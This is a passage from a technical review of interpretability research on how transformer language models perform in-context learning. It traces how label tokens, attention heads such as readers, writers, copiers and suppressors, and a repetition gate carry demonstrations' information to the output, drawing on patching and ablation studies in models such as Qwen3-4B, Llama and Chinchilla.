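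The final token's representation already combines the contributions from all the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues put their vectors there and overrode a full set of conflicting demonstrations. Repeating Cheng and Zhang's layer-by-layer replacement at the final token, with the same eight tasks and a dummy query, would show whether a single position is enough in their setup too.

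## Tracing labels from the examples to the query

The final token gets information from the demonstrations through attention heads. To find out which tokens this information comes from, researchers block or replace what one position receives from another. An early attempt suggested that most of it comes from the label tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J. They used four text-classification datasets with meaningful labels such as "positive", and usually gave one demonstration per class. To estimate how much each attention connection in GPT2-XL mattered, they multiplied its weight by the gradient of the loss:

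$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A connection scores highly if its attention weight is large and a small change to that weight would affect the loss. Connections from the text to the label words scored highly in early layers, while connections from the label words to the final token scored highest in later layers.

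They then stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers noticeably changed the models' answers. Doing it in the last five made little difference, and so did isolating random other words. The evidence for the second half of the route, from the labels to the final token, was only correlational. In late layers, the final token's attention to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5.

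If the label words collect the useful information, the model should be able to answer without the rest of the demonstrations. To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the stored states of only the label words and the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.82% to 55.59%, although GPT2-XL's fell from 51.90% to 45.04%. GPT-J scored 40.83% when given the labels and formatting as plain text, so the stored states contain more than the words. The label words weren't enough without the formatting, because the model then gave common words like "the" a higher probability than any label.

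### Merging and retrieving

Cho and colleagues found that the colon before each label encodes the sentence. They propose two further steps. First, heads copy the colon's state into the label token, which merges the sentence with its label. Then other heads at the final token attend to label tokens whose merged states resemble the query's state, and copy them.

One test of the merging step measured how similar the colon's state was to the label token's state one layer later, using "A", "B" and "C" as labels so that the labels' meanings couldn't inflate the result. The similarity rose sharply once the colon had finished encoding the sentence. About the same number of heads attended from the label to its colon whether the label was right or wrong, so the copying doesn't seem to depend on whether the label fits the sentence.

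The merged state depends on whether the label is correct. Probes trained at the colon were more accurate at identifying the sentence's class when applied at a correct label than at a wrong one. Cho and colleagues think that the sentence and the label partly share directions in the state, so a correct label reinforces the class and a wrong one partly cancels it. They suggest that this is why Min and colleagues' random labels did so little harm. This explanation could only apply to labels with a meaning, since a label like "foo" would neither reinforce nor cancel the class.

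For the retrieval step, they looked for attention heads that gave the label tokens at least five times the attention they would get from an even spread. More than half of these heads didn't favour the labels of the right class. The ones that did overlapped partly across datasets.

Finally, they cut connections in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.55% with four demonstrations. The figures below are for cuts in every layer.

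| Connections cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Random connections cut instead |
|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration's text to its colon | -30.60 | -1.61 |
| Each demonstration's colon to its label | -3.42 | -0.18 |
| Labels to the final token | -10.22 | -0.06 |
| Colons to later colons | -1.56 | not given |
| (No demonstrations at all) | -17.90 | |

Without the connections from the labels to the final token, the model still scored almost 8 points higher than it did with no demonstrations, so the demonstrations must also help in some other way. The final token may copy from earlier colons, where the model has already predicted a label, although cutting all of those connections lowered the score only slightly. Cho and colleagues also suggest that several copies of the circuit run in parallel, and that the encoded sentence can affect the output layer directly. This direct effect would explain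 how the model performs the task with no demonstrations, but not why demonstrations help.

The first row is odd because cutting the text off from the colons made the model perform worse than it did with no demonstrations. Yet cutting either of the two measured routes out of the colons had little effect. Perhaps each route compensates when the other is cut. A colon cut off from its sentence may also pass on misleading information, in which case the method itself caused part of the 30.60-point loss.

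### What demonstrations pass to one another

Cutting a connection can show that it matters, but not whether a given set of connections is enough. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* by keeping a chosen set of connections in Gemma-2 2B and corrupting the rest. Along a corrupted connection, the receiving position got keys and values from a prompt with the same separators but random words in place of the inputs and outputs.

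The simplest set had three kinds of connection: from each demonstration's input to its output, from every output to the final token, and from the query to the final token. No demonstration could pass anything to another. When this wasn't enough, Bakalova and colleagues added links between demonstrations, mostly from each input or output to the next one. With ten demonstrations, the accuracies were:

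| Task | Intact model | Demonstrations kept separate | With links between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | no links needed |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The demonstrations exchange information mainly in the lower half of the layers, and the final token collects it mostly in the middle and upper layers. The heads with the highest function-vector scores mostly take part in this second step. The same sets of connections also recovered at least 90% of the accuracy of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

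To find out what the connections carry, Bakalova and colleagues changed the prompt that supplied the keys and values. Performance did not drop when the final token read from the outputs of entirely different demonstrations of the same task, so these connections carry the rule rather than particular words. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, ruined performance on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching people to sports, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy, presumably because it already stores which sport each person plays and only needs the demonstrations to indicate that the answer should be a sport. This is a more specific explanation of why random labels can be harmless, and it predicts that they will be harmful on tasks like country to capital. Between demonstrations, the connections mostly carry the type of input or output, and sometimes the rule.

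Links between demonstrations matter more when some of the demonstrations are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs were like "put", whose past tense is the same word. The intact model scored 95%, but the version with separate demonstrations scored 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Including a larger set of links raised accuracy to 89.9%.

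Surprisingly, it is the states of the clear demonstrations that need to contain information about the others. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46% when the final token read states for the clear verbs taken from a prompt without ambiguous ones. The same replacement for the ambiguous verbs did not lower accuracy. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that when demonstrations exchange information, the clear ones receive more attention. The drop in accuracy could come from the same effect, because the replacement changed the keys, which help determine attention, as well as the values.

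#### Does the sentence pass through the separator?

In Cho and colleagues' account, information about the sentence reaches the label through the colon. Bakalova and colleagues found that the model needed almost none of the connections through separators. On the country-to-capital task, corrupting all of these connections except those involving the final separator only reduced accuracy from 88% to 85%.

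The two methods remove different information. The corrupted prompts kept every separator, so these positions could still signal that a demonstration was there, while setting attention to zero removes that signal too. The separators also differed: Bakalova and colleagues used a tab, and Cho and colleagues used a colon after a word like "sentiment", which may prompt the model to gather the relevant information there. Cutting the connection between the colon and its label caused a drop of only 3.42 points, and the label could still attend to the sentence directly. This direct route is probably more important for the label token, but removing the separators' connections still lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on the ambiguous past-tense prompts.

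### A key and a value at each label token

The lookup Gao and Gao describe works only if each label token holds both its label and the class of the sentence before it. They propose that attention heads read the class through their key vectors and the label through their value vectors. In "The bread came out warm and soft -> foo", the state at "foo" would supply "pleasant" as a key and "foo" as a value.

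The class and the label can be changed separately. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changes the labels but keeps the classes. Replacing the bread sentence with "The bread came out burnt and dry", still followed by "foo", changes that example's class but keeps its label. If the proposal is right, the effect of changing the labels should travel through the values, and the effect of changing the class through the keys. Gao and Gao tested this by patching only the keys or only the values from the changed prompt into the original one. The table shows the effect on the margin in Qwen3-4B, in nats. The last two columns are for the eight heads that read the label tokens most selectively.

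| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels | -7.18 | +0.56 | -2.16 |
| Change one sentence's class | -2.87 | -0.55 | +0.10 |

The signs fit the proposal because, in both rows, only the predicted side moves the margin in the direction of the full effect. The full effects aren't comparable, because the two experiments used different prompts. Eight heads account for only part of either effect. Patching the values that all heads in layers 21 to 29 take from the label tokens produced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Heads in this model share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in those layers accounted for about half of it.

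As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by 0.08 nats, with an interval that included zero, and no patch from this prompt changed it by more than 0.06 nats. So a label token may record other things about its sentence, but only the class seems to affect the answer.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer exactly reproduces the effect of exchanging the labels, but as Gao and Gao acknowledge, this would happen even in an untrained transformer. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the patch supplies the entire difference. For the changed sentence, Gao and Gao attribute 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys in layers 21 to 29, but their table of effects lists that figure for keys and values together. The separate figures for the eight heads are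 better evidence that the keys carry the class.

### How the class gets to the label token

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23, which Gao and Gao call "writers", attend from each label token to the words of its own sentence and add the class to the label token's state. This is more consistent with the direct connection that Bakalova and colleagues found than with a route through the separator.

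No single writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, though the top twenty together account for 64 to 92%. Removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. Their output is easier to identify than the heads themselves. For a given task, it lies along a single direction shared by both labels, with "pleasant" at one end and "unpleasant" at the other.

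The class also seems to need several layers to form. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label tokens by hand, on tasks the model didn't manage by itself. Adding it all at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the gain from the single addition to 0.20 nats but increased the gain from the spread addition to 0.69. They think each layer reworks what earlier layers have written, and that a single large addition would bypass this process.

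Wang, Li and colleagues changed the models' answers by isolating the label words in only the first five layers, well before any writers in Qwen3-4B. GPT2-XL and GPT-J may merge sentences and labels earlier than Qwen3-4B does. But the test blocked everything before the label, including the formatting. The early layers may add information to the label token that it follows "Sentiment:", and later heads could need this information before they add the class.

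### Matching the new sentence to the stored classes

The model needs the class of the new sentence before it can look up a label at the final token. Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, which changed the margin by 1.33 nats in Qwen3-4B. They then patched individual head outputs from the changed prompt into the original. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, together produced 0.53 nats, or 40% of the effect. Random pairs of heads from the same layers produced less than 0.05 nats.

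These heads write a direction nearly perpendicular to the one the label tokens hold (cosine similarity 0.07). Attention can still match the two states because it compares them only after separate learned matrices have turned them into query and key vectors. The two heads' output is well suited to those matrices, with about 64% of its energy (squared length) in directions that affect how later heads match classes, compared with 4% in a random subspace of the same size. When Gao and Gao kept the attention queries in layers 24 to 35 at their original values, only 0.04 of the 0.53 nats remained, so the signal affects where later heads attend.

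The signal might be the search key that Tao and colleagues moved when they swapped the final token's state. The two heads are at roughly the same relative depth in Qwen3-4B as the layers where the swap worked best in Gemma-7B. But the models and tasks differ, so this is only a guess.

Around ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, do the matching and copying. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao also replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a prompt that differed in the class of one sentence. This change alone produced about 60% of the difference in margin between the two prompts. *In-Context Fixation* likewise finds that the heads that promote demonstrated labels are sufficient but not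 necessary for the effect, which suggests that many heads contribute to it.

Qwen3-4B never learned to label words by parity, and its states at the final token don't linearly encode parity. When Gao and Gao added a class direction by hand, both to the label tokens that matched the query and to the final token, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of these places had almost no effect, as expected if the model has to match the two. They had to pick out the matching labels themselves, so the test shows that the lookup works when something supplies the classes, but not that the model could learn parity.

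#### Similarity to the query

Cho and colleagues also think that heads attend to demonstrations that resemble the query, but Bakalova and colleagues found no sign of this. They replaced the keys or the queries in the final step with ones from other valid prompts for the same task, which should have disrupted any matching between particular words. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points on each of the five tasks.

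The type of task probably explains the difference, as it may for the similar result in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which also came from word mappings. Replacing one country with another is also more like Gao and Gao's same-class control, which had no effect either, than like their change of class. A direct test would be to replace the keys in a "foo"/"bar" prompt with keys from another valid prompt that has the pleasant and unpleasant sentences in a different order. If the model looks up labels by class, it should then choose the wrong labels.

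### The gate

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the prompt contains nothing useful. The reader heads put their unused attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Gao and Gao found that a signal at the final token controls how much attention goes there, and that it depends on whether any label has appeared more than once.

They first suspected something like this because of how accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. With one demonstration per class, the model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so the model presumably often produced neither. With two demonstrations per class, accuracy was 60 to 80%, and with six it was 96%. The model can retrieve the right label even when it appears only once, if the other labels in the prompt repeat.

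The stronger evidence for a gate comes from pairs of prompts with the same four sentences but different labels, since better accuracy with more demonstrations would not be surprising even without a gate. In one prompt, labels repeat, so they might be "foo", "bar", "bar" and "foo". In the other, no label repeats, so they might be "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz". At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the final token's states for the two kinds of prompt differ along one direction, which correctly separated every pair that Gao and Gao held back for testing. The average position along this direction was about +18 with repeated labels and -21 without.

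Information about repetition reaches the final token in two steps. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label, and heads in layers 20 to 23 then collect the result from all the label tokens. Removing the sixteen heads lowered the signal from +18.3 to -0.3, about halfway to its value without repeats. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. In a later experiment with new prompts, removing the same heads lowered the signal only from 18 to 13, so even the half attributed to these heads is uncertain.

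To see what the signal does, Gao and Gao added it to prompts without repeated labels. In three readers, the first token's pre-softmax score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to those of matching labels. This reduces the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on a matching label by a factor of 6 to 38. A random direction of the same length changed the scores by at most 0.2 nats. The signal also helped the readers distinguish matching labels from the others, but that effect was only about a seventh as large.

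The gate also affects the answer, though mostly by other routes than the one just described. With the sixteen repeat-detecting heads removed, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats, and by 0.90 at twice the strength. Deleting the signal from the queries of twenty readers reduced these gains to 0.43 and 0.61, so about a quarter to a third of the effect goes through those queries. The rest might go through other readers that each respond weakly, or through unidentified parts.

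There is some doubt about what the gate responds to. When the labels are "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz", two different labels follow sentences of the query's class, but Gao and Gao count only one of them as correct. A model could reasonably be less confident in this case, since the prompt gives little evidence that labels mark classes. Wang, Li and colleagues mostly used one demonstration per class, so no label repeated, and their models still seemed to read from the label words. But those labels had meanings, and the models were much older.

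In the Qwen3 family, the gate doesn't seem to depend on model size. Gao and Gao fitted the direction separately in each model. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.95 at 1.7 billion and 1.11 at 8 billion. At 4 billion the gain was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, but adding the direction at twice the strength gave a clear gain of 0.78.

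### Differences between the three models

Gao and Gao repeated much of this in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted a link as replicated if the same intervention had a clear effect in the same direction and the control had none.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers share the work | yes | yes | not tested |
| Heads that encode the query's class | two carry 40% | spread over many | spread over many |
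| Share of a class change that twenty readers carry | 57–60% | all of it | 45–54% |
| Gate signal lowers the first token's score | yes | yes | not tested |
| Removing the repeat detectors weakens the gate signal | yes | yes | yes |
| The same removal affects the margin as predicted | yes | no | no |

The last row shows the clearest failure to replicate. Removing the repeat-detecting heads raised the margin by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 but lowered it by 0.39 in Llama, which Gao and Gao don't count as a replication. They think these heads also carry other information, so removing them does more than close the gate. The later part of the route did replicate. Adding the gate signal raised the margin in both models, and deleting it from the readers' queries undid 12 to 46% of the gain in SmolLM3 and 37 to 79% in Llama.

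Llama's gate is also much weaker than Qwen's, and Llama gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama, the heads that score highest on the usual test for induction keep the readers' attention on the first token, and removing those heads raises the margin by about a nat. Llama's readers are in layers 14 to 27 of 28, while Qwen's are in layers 21 to 29 of 36. Llama's readers are also harder to detect. Removing twenty of them caused a loss of 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations but had no measurable effect with six.

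The evidence that the class is stored as a key is also weaker outside Qwen. Changing a sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3, compared with 2.87 in Qwen, though the prompts differed. The effect in Llama came almost entirely from layers 7 to 20, which suggests that the class reaches the label tokens in the middle of the network. But that experiment patched keys and values together, so we can't tell which carried the class.

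### When the example's answer carries a format

In arithmetic, the model already knows the rule, so a demonstration has less to teach. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts with a single worked example:

```
1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =
```

They used Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B, and kept only problems that a model solved with the example but not without it. They then patched states from the run with the example into the run without it. In Pythia-12B, patching helped most at the example's result, "8", in early layers and at the final equals sign in later layers. In a separate analysis of OPT-6.7B, information moved directly from the result to the final equals sign after processing in the first 12 to 19 layers. As with "foo" and "bar", the example's answer token is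 the main source of the information.

To find out what it passes on, they altered the example. The last column shows how much patching the first layer's MLP output at the result token shifted Pythia-12B's scores towards the right answer.

| Example | Accuracy | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 100% | 3.16 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = 15 | 37.4% | 2.53 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = eight | 30.6% | 1.53 |
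| 1 + 3 + 4 = fifteen | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = x | 0% | 0.71 |

A correct result in the wrong format reduced accuracy more than a wrong result in the right format. Replacing the numbers being added with words, as in "alpha + house + x = 8", reduced it less than either, to 69.4%. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the result token mainly passes on the pattern of the answer rather than any arithmetic. Their logit lens results support this, because the example's partial sums, such as 1 + 3, became readable only in late layers, after the example's information had already moved to the final equals sign.

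Similar evidence came from a function vector averaged over examples with different operations, which probably couldn't specify addition or multiplication. Adding it to numerical problems without an example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, while a real example raised it to 76.7%, so a real example may provide something besides format in this newer model.

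The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the patches. Accuracy differs by only 7 points between a wrong number and a wrong format, and the model often answered in the example's format, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been correct sums written as words. The original example scored 100% because of how Polyakov and colleagues chose the problems. Any change to the example would probably have lowered that score, so the fall to 37.4% may overstate how much a correct result matters.

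The arithmetic results are compatible with Gao and Gao's account. A prompt with one sum has no classes to match and no repeated label, so the lookup and the gate would not be needed. The model only needs to identify the type of answer, such as a numeral. For capitals it needs the rule as well, and for "foo" and "bar" it needs each sentence's class and label. This would explain why three studies find the same route, from the answer tokens to the final token, but disagree about what information it carries. Running all three kinds of prompt in one model with the same patches could test this explanation.

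An undated forum post, *Labelling, Variables, and In-Context Learning in Llama2*, describes a different kind of storage. In its toy example, the prompt links names to objects, such as "Bob" to a red square. The post reports that the model passes on a pointer, something like "the third item in the list", and later fetches the object from that position. This might suit a list of distinct objects better than two classes, because the model has to recover one particular object from the list, while any pleasant sentence will do for a class. To test whether the model passes on a pointer or a copy, a researcher could take Bob's state from a prompt where the third item is a red square and patch it into a prompt where the third item is a blue circle. If the state holds a pointer, the model should answer with the blue circle.

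## From a retrieved label to the output token

Once the reader heads have copied "foo" to the final token, the model still has to give "foo" a higher probability than "bar". Only one rescaling and the output layer come after the last transformer layer, and both are simple enough that researchers can trace the margin between "foo" and "bar" back to the heads and MLPs that contributed to it.

Let *x* be the final token's vector after the last layer and $u_y$ the output layer's vector for token *y*. The rescaling divides *x* by its root-mean-square size $\rho$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant in $\gamma$, so the score of *y* is

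$$\mathrm{logit}(y) = \frac{u_y \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{\rho}$$

The softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same total. That total cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so for a correct label *y* and an alternative *y′*

$$\text{margin} = \frac{w \cdot x}{\rho}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

The vector *x* is itself a sum of the starting vector *e*, the output $a_i$ of every head and the output $m_\ell$ of every MLP. Therefore

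$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_\ell w \cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the margin. Gao and Gao recorded the terms and added them up, and the total matched the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. The table below gives the Qwen3-4B figures with twelve demonstrations, and its last column shows how they change when the query belongs to the other class.

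| Component | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | -1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | -0.36 |
| Late MLPs | -0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | -0.01 | -0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | -1.33 |

A margin of 0.68 nats makes the correct label about twice as probable as the other one. Heads in the last six layers write almost all of this margin. Gao and Gao call these heads copiers because they think the heads turn the label that the readers have collected into a score. Fourteen heads account for half of the change in the last column, and 46 account for 80% of it.

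The decomposition credits whichever component wrote last, so it can't measure how much the model depends on a component. Attention in the readers' layers writes only 0.14 nats directly, but removing twenty readers lowers the margin by 0.74 nats. Direct contributions can also overstate a component's effect. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven copiers with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero.

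### Three routes out of the reader heads

The readers' output could reach the output layer through late attention heads, through late MLPs, or directly. To measure each route, Gao and Gao again patched the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt in which one demonstration's sentence belonged to the other class. They then held the late attention heads' inputs at their original values so that the heads couldn't respond to the patch, and afterwards did the same for the late MLPs. The table gives the effect on the margin, in nats, for prompts with rare made-up words as labels.

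| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers patched | -1.08 | -2.16 | -0.86 |
| Late attention also held | -0.81 | -1.38 | -1.02 |
| Late attention and MLPs held | -0.39 | -0.79 | -1.09 |

In Qwen3-4B, late attention accounts for 25% of the effect, late MLPs for 39%, and the remaining 36% passes through neither. With labels like "foo" and "bar", the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%, respectively. The share that passes through neither may not be entirely direct, because heads and MLPs below layer 30 could still pass the signal on.

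The late MLPs opposed the change in the answer in Qwen3-4B's decomposition but passed on 30 to 39% of it in the patching experiment, and these results are hard to reconcile. The MLPs may respond differently to a new query, which the decomposition used, than to a changed demonstration, which the patch used.

In Llama, holding the late layers didn't reduce the effect at all, so Gao and Gao conclude that Llama's readers reach the output without a late relay. But they held only layers 22 to 27, and the readers start at layer 14, so they would have missed a relay in between. Still, a separate set of copiers in the last layers doesn't seem to be a general part of the pathway.

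It's also unclear whether the copiers do what Tao and colleagues call verbalization. If the readers copy "foo", the model has chosen the word before the copiers act, and the copiers would only move it into a form that the output layer can read, or make it more probable. Tao and colleagues patched the whole state between prompts with different label words. Patching only the readers' outputs in the same way would show whether the readers or a later stage chooses the word.

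### Heads that push against the copied label

Removing heads usually lowers the margin, but removing one set of 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen3-4B raised it by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it. Removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22 nats. Gao and Gao call these suppressor heads "brakes" and found that they lower the score of the label the model saw most recently.

This corrects the readers' bias towards recent demonstrations. The bias grows by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label token to the last, enough to give the last about twice the attention of the first. Without the suppressors, the model tends to answer with the last label. Reordering the twelve demonstrations with the suppressors in place doesn't change the average margin, but it still shifts the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

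Recency alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 1.39 nats. If the last label is wrong about as often as it is right, lowering its score should help about as often as it hurts. The suppressors must also lower the score of the correct label, which fits Gao and Gao's description of them as heads that suppress whatever label the model is copying.

Testing one head at a time would not reveal the suppressors in Llama. Of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27, none individually changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by less than 0.03. But removing the 24 highest-ranked suppressors together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

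The suppressors' origin is unknown. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because a recency bias reduces accuracy more on such prompts. But after 400 training steps, removing the suppressors raised the margin by 1.32 nats, about the same as the 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few demonstrations.

### Why so many weak heads

No head in Qwen3-4B writes more than 0.2 nats of the margin directly. Suppose a head puts a share *m* of its attention on label tokens, whose value inputs differ by $\Delta v$ between the two labels. If $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, its direct contribution *c* satisfies

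$$|c| \le \frac{m\,\lVert W_{OV}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

If each head can contribute at most $\beta$ to the margin in either direction, a margin of $M$ requires at least $M/\beta$ heads. With $\beta = 0.2$ nats, a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Changing the margin by 1.3 nats requires at least four, because a single head's contribution can change from +0.2 to -0.2, a difference of 0.4 nats.

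Gao and Gao argue that the model uses so many heads because of this limited output, not because the signal is weak. A single reader's attention already distinguishes the two classes by 0.2 to 0.4 nats. But the 0.2-nat figure is a measurement of trained heads, not an architectural limit, so the bound doesn't explain why training left each head so weak. Seven is also far fewer than the roughly ninety readers they found.

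Amplifying three readers does not fully make up for removing the other seventeen, so the seventeen must carry information that the three lack, not just strengthen the output. Doubling the output of the three raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. When Gao and Gao removed the other seventeen, the margin fell by 0.89, and multiplying the output of the three by four recovered only about half of the loss. With labels like "foo", it recovered almost nothing. Multiplying by eight made the loss worse.

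### Keeping only the named heads

Even if every head in an account has a real effect, the account may leave out most of what the model needs. To check for such omissions, Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the final token. All other positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the label tokens but not how those tokens acquire their information.

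The result depends heavily on the replacement. The table shows the margin for labels like "foo" and "bar", which is 0.55 nats in the intact model. The last two rows are calculated from the reported changes.

| Replacement | Named heads kept | Named | Random | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | 67 | -0.88 | -0.79 | -0.81 |
| Output from a similar prompt | 79 | +0.27 | -0.10 | -0.14 |
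| Output from a similar prompt | 189 | +1.44 | -0.09 | not given |

Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text doesn't show whether a set of heads is good or bad. The named heads look useless in this test, but keeping random heads or no heads gives much the same margin. These averages are 2.5 times further from a head's own output than the average over few-shot prompts is. Replacing a thousand heads with them probably gives the late layers a final-token state they never normally receive.

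Replacing the outputs with those from a similar prompt works better, but that prompt has to be chosen carefully. Gao and Gao's dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different label words, and they first took the replacement outputs from the next prompt. That prompt often had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the heads they meant to remove still carried information about the right class. As a result, the 79 heads appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats. After they corrected this, the 79 heads fell 0.28 nats short of the intact model and kept about half of the margin. On prompts with rare-word labels, the heads kept 59%.

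Gao and Gao expanded the set of named heads from 67 to 79 by removing the unnamed heads one at a time and adding the twelve that seemed to matter most. This kind of search can miss heads that compensate for one another. In layers 22 and 23, removing the unnamed heads together worsened predictions on rare-word prompts by 0.36 nats, while the effects of removing them separately added up to only 0.01 nats. A later search, on prompts with meaningful label words, added 110 more heads, bringing the total to 189, or about 16% of the model's 1,152 heads.

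Gao and Gao consider this set of 189 heads complete in the layers where the lookup happens, since it loses none of the margin. A random set of the same size fails, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the 189 heads produce a margin of 1.44 nats, more than two and a half times the intact model's, so they don't reproduce the model's confidence. On balance, the excluded heads reduce the margin. The match is better in Llama, where 163 heads come within 0.03 nats of the intact margin for labels like "foo", though they exceed it by 0.75 nats for rare words.

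### Conversion or a late rise in confidence

The margin could grow in late layers because those layers convert an answer into a word, or because an earlier layer has already determined the word and later layers make it more probable. To show a conversion, researchers need to find an intermediate state that leads to different words when the prompt calls for different words, as in Tao and colleagues' swaps.

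Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave an early description of the late stages in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens to prompts with one demonstration, such as a question about Somalia's capital followed by one about Poland's. In the 24-layer GPT2-Medium, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They call the three stages argument formation ("Poland" becomes the top word), function application ("Warsaw" replaces it) and saturation (the top word stops changing).

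The switch usually came from an MLP. Merullo and colleagues saved the MLP's output from one prompt, then gave the model a meaningless repeated sequence whose next word should have been "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved output, the top prediction became "Beijing". Across many examples, such replacements made the right word the top prediction 21.3% of the time for naming capital cities, 53.5% for capitalising a word and 7.8% for past tenses.

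Function application is therefore a conversion, but it belongs to the inference stage because it turns a question into its answer. Saturation involves no conversion. The pattern also disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. After "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the model reached "Warsaw" at layer 16 without first passing through "Poland". Since "foo" is always in the prompt, these stages may not apply to it.

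One of the tasks resembles verbalization. The model has to name an object's colour, which the prompt gives as "brown", but the demonstration's answer is capitalised, so the model should say "Brown". When Merullo and colleagues removed the top third of GPT2-Medium's MLPs, accuracy fell from 41% to 4.5%. When they instead replaced those MLPs with a vector that capitalises words, accuracy was 29.5%. In this task, late MLPs change the form of an answer to match a demonstration, although only by capitalising its first letter.

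### From an option to its letter

In multiple-choice questions, the answer and the output are clearly different. If the question is what color corn is and option A is "yellow", the model has to work out that corn is yellow and then output "A".

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They measured direct contributions much as Gao and Gao later did, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 from a question with a different correct letter transferred most of the model's performance on that question.

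The conversion seems to take two steps. First, a head in layer 24 attends from the final token to the text of the correct option. Then later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads, use this information to find the letter in front of that option and copy it. Almost all of the layer-24 head's effect on the answer comes through these later heads. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched.

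Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct-letter heads match options by their position in the list, such as "second item". They reduced the heads' query and key vectors to three dimensions with no loss of performance. But when they replaced A to D with random letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. So the heads seem to use both the position in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

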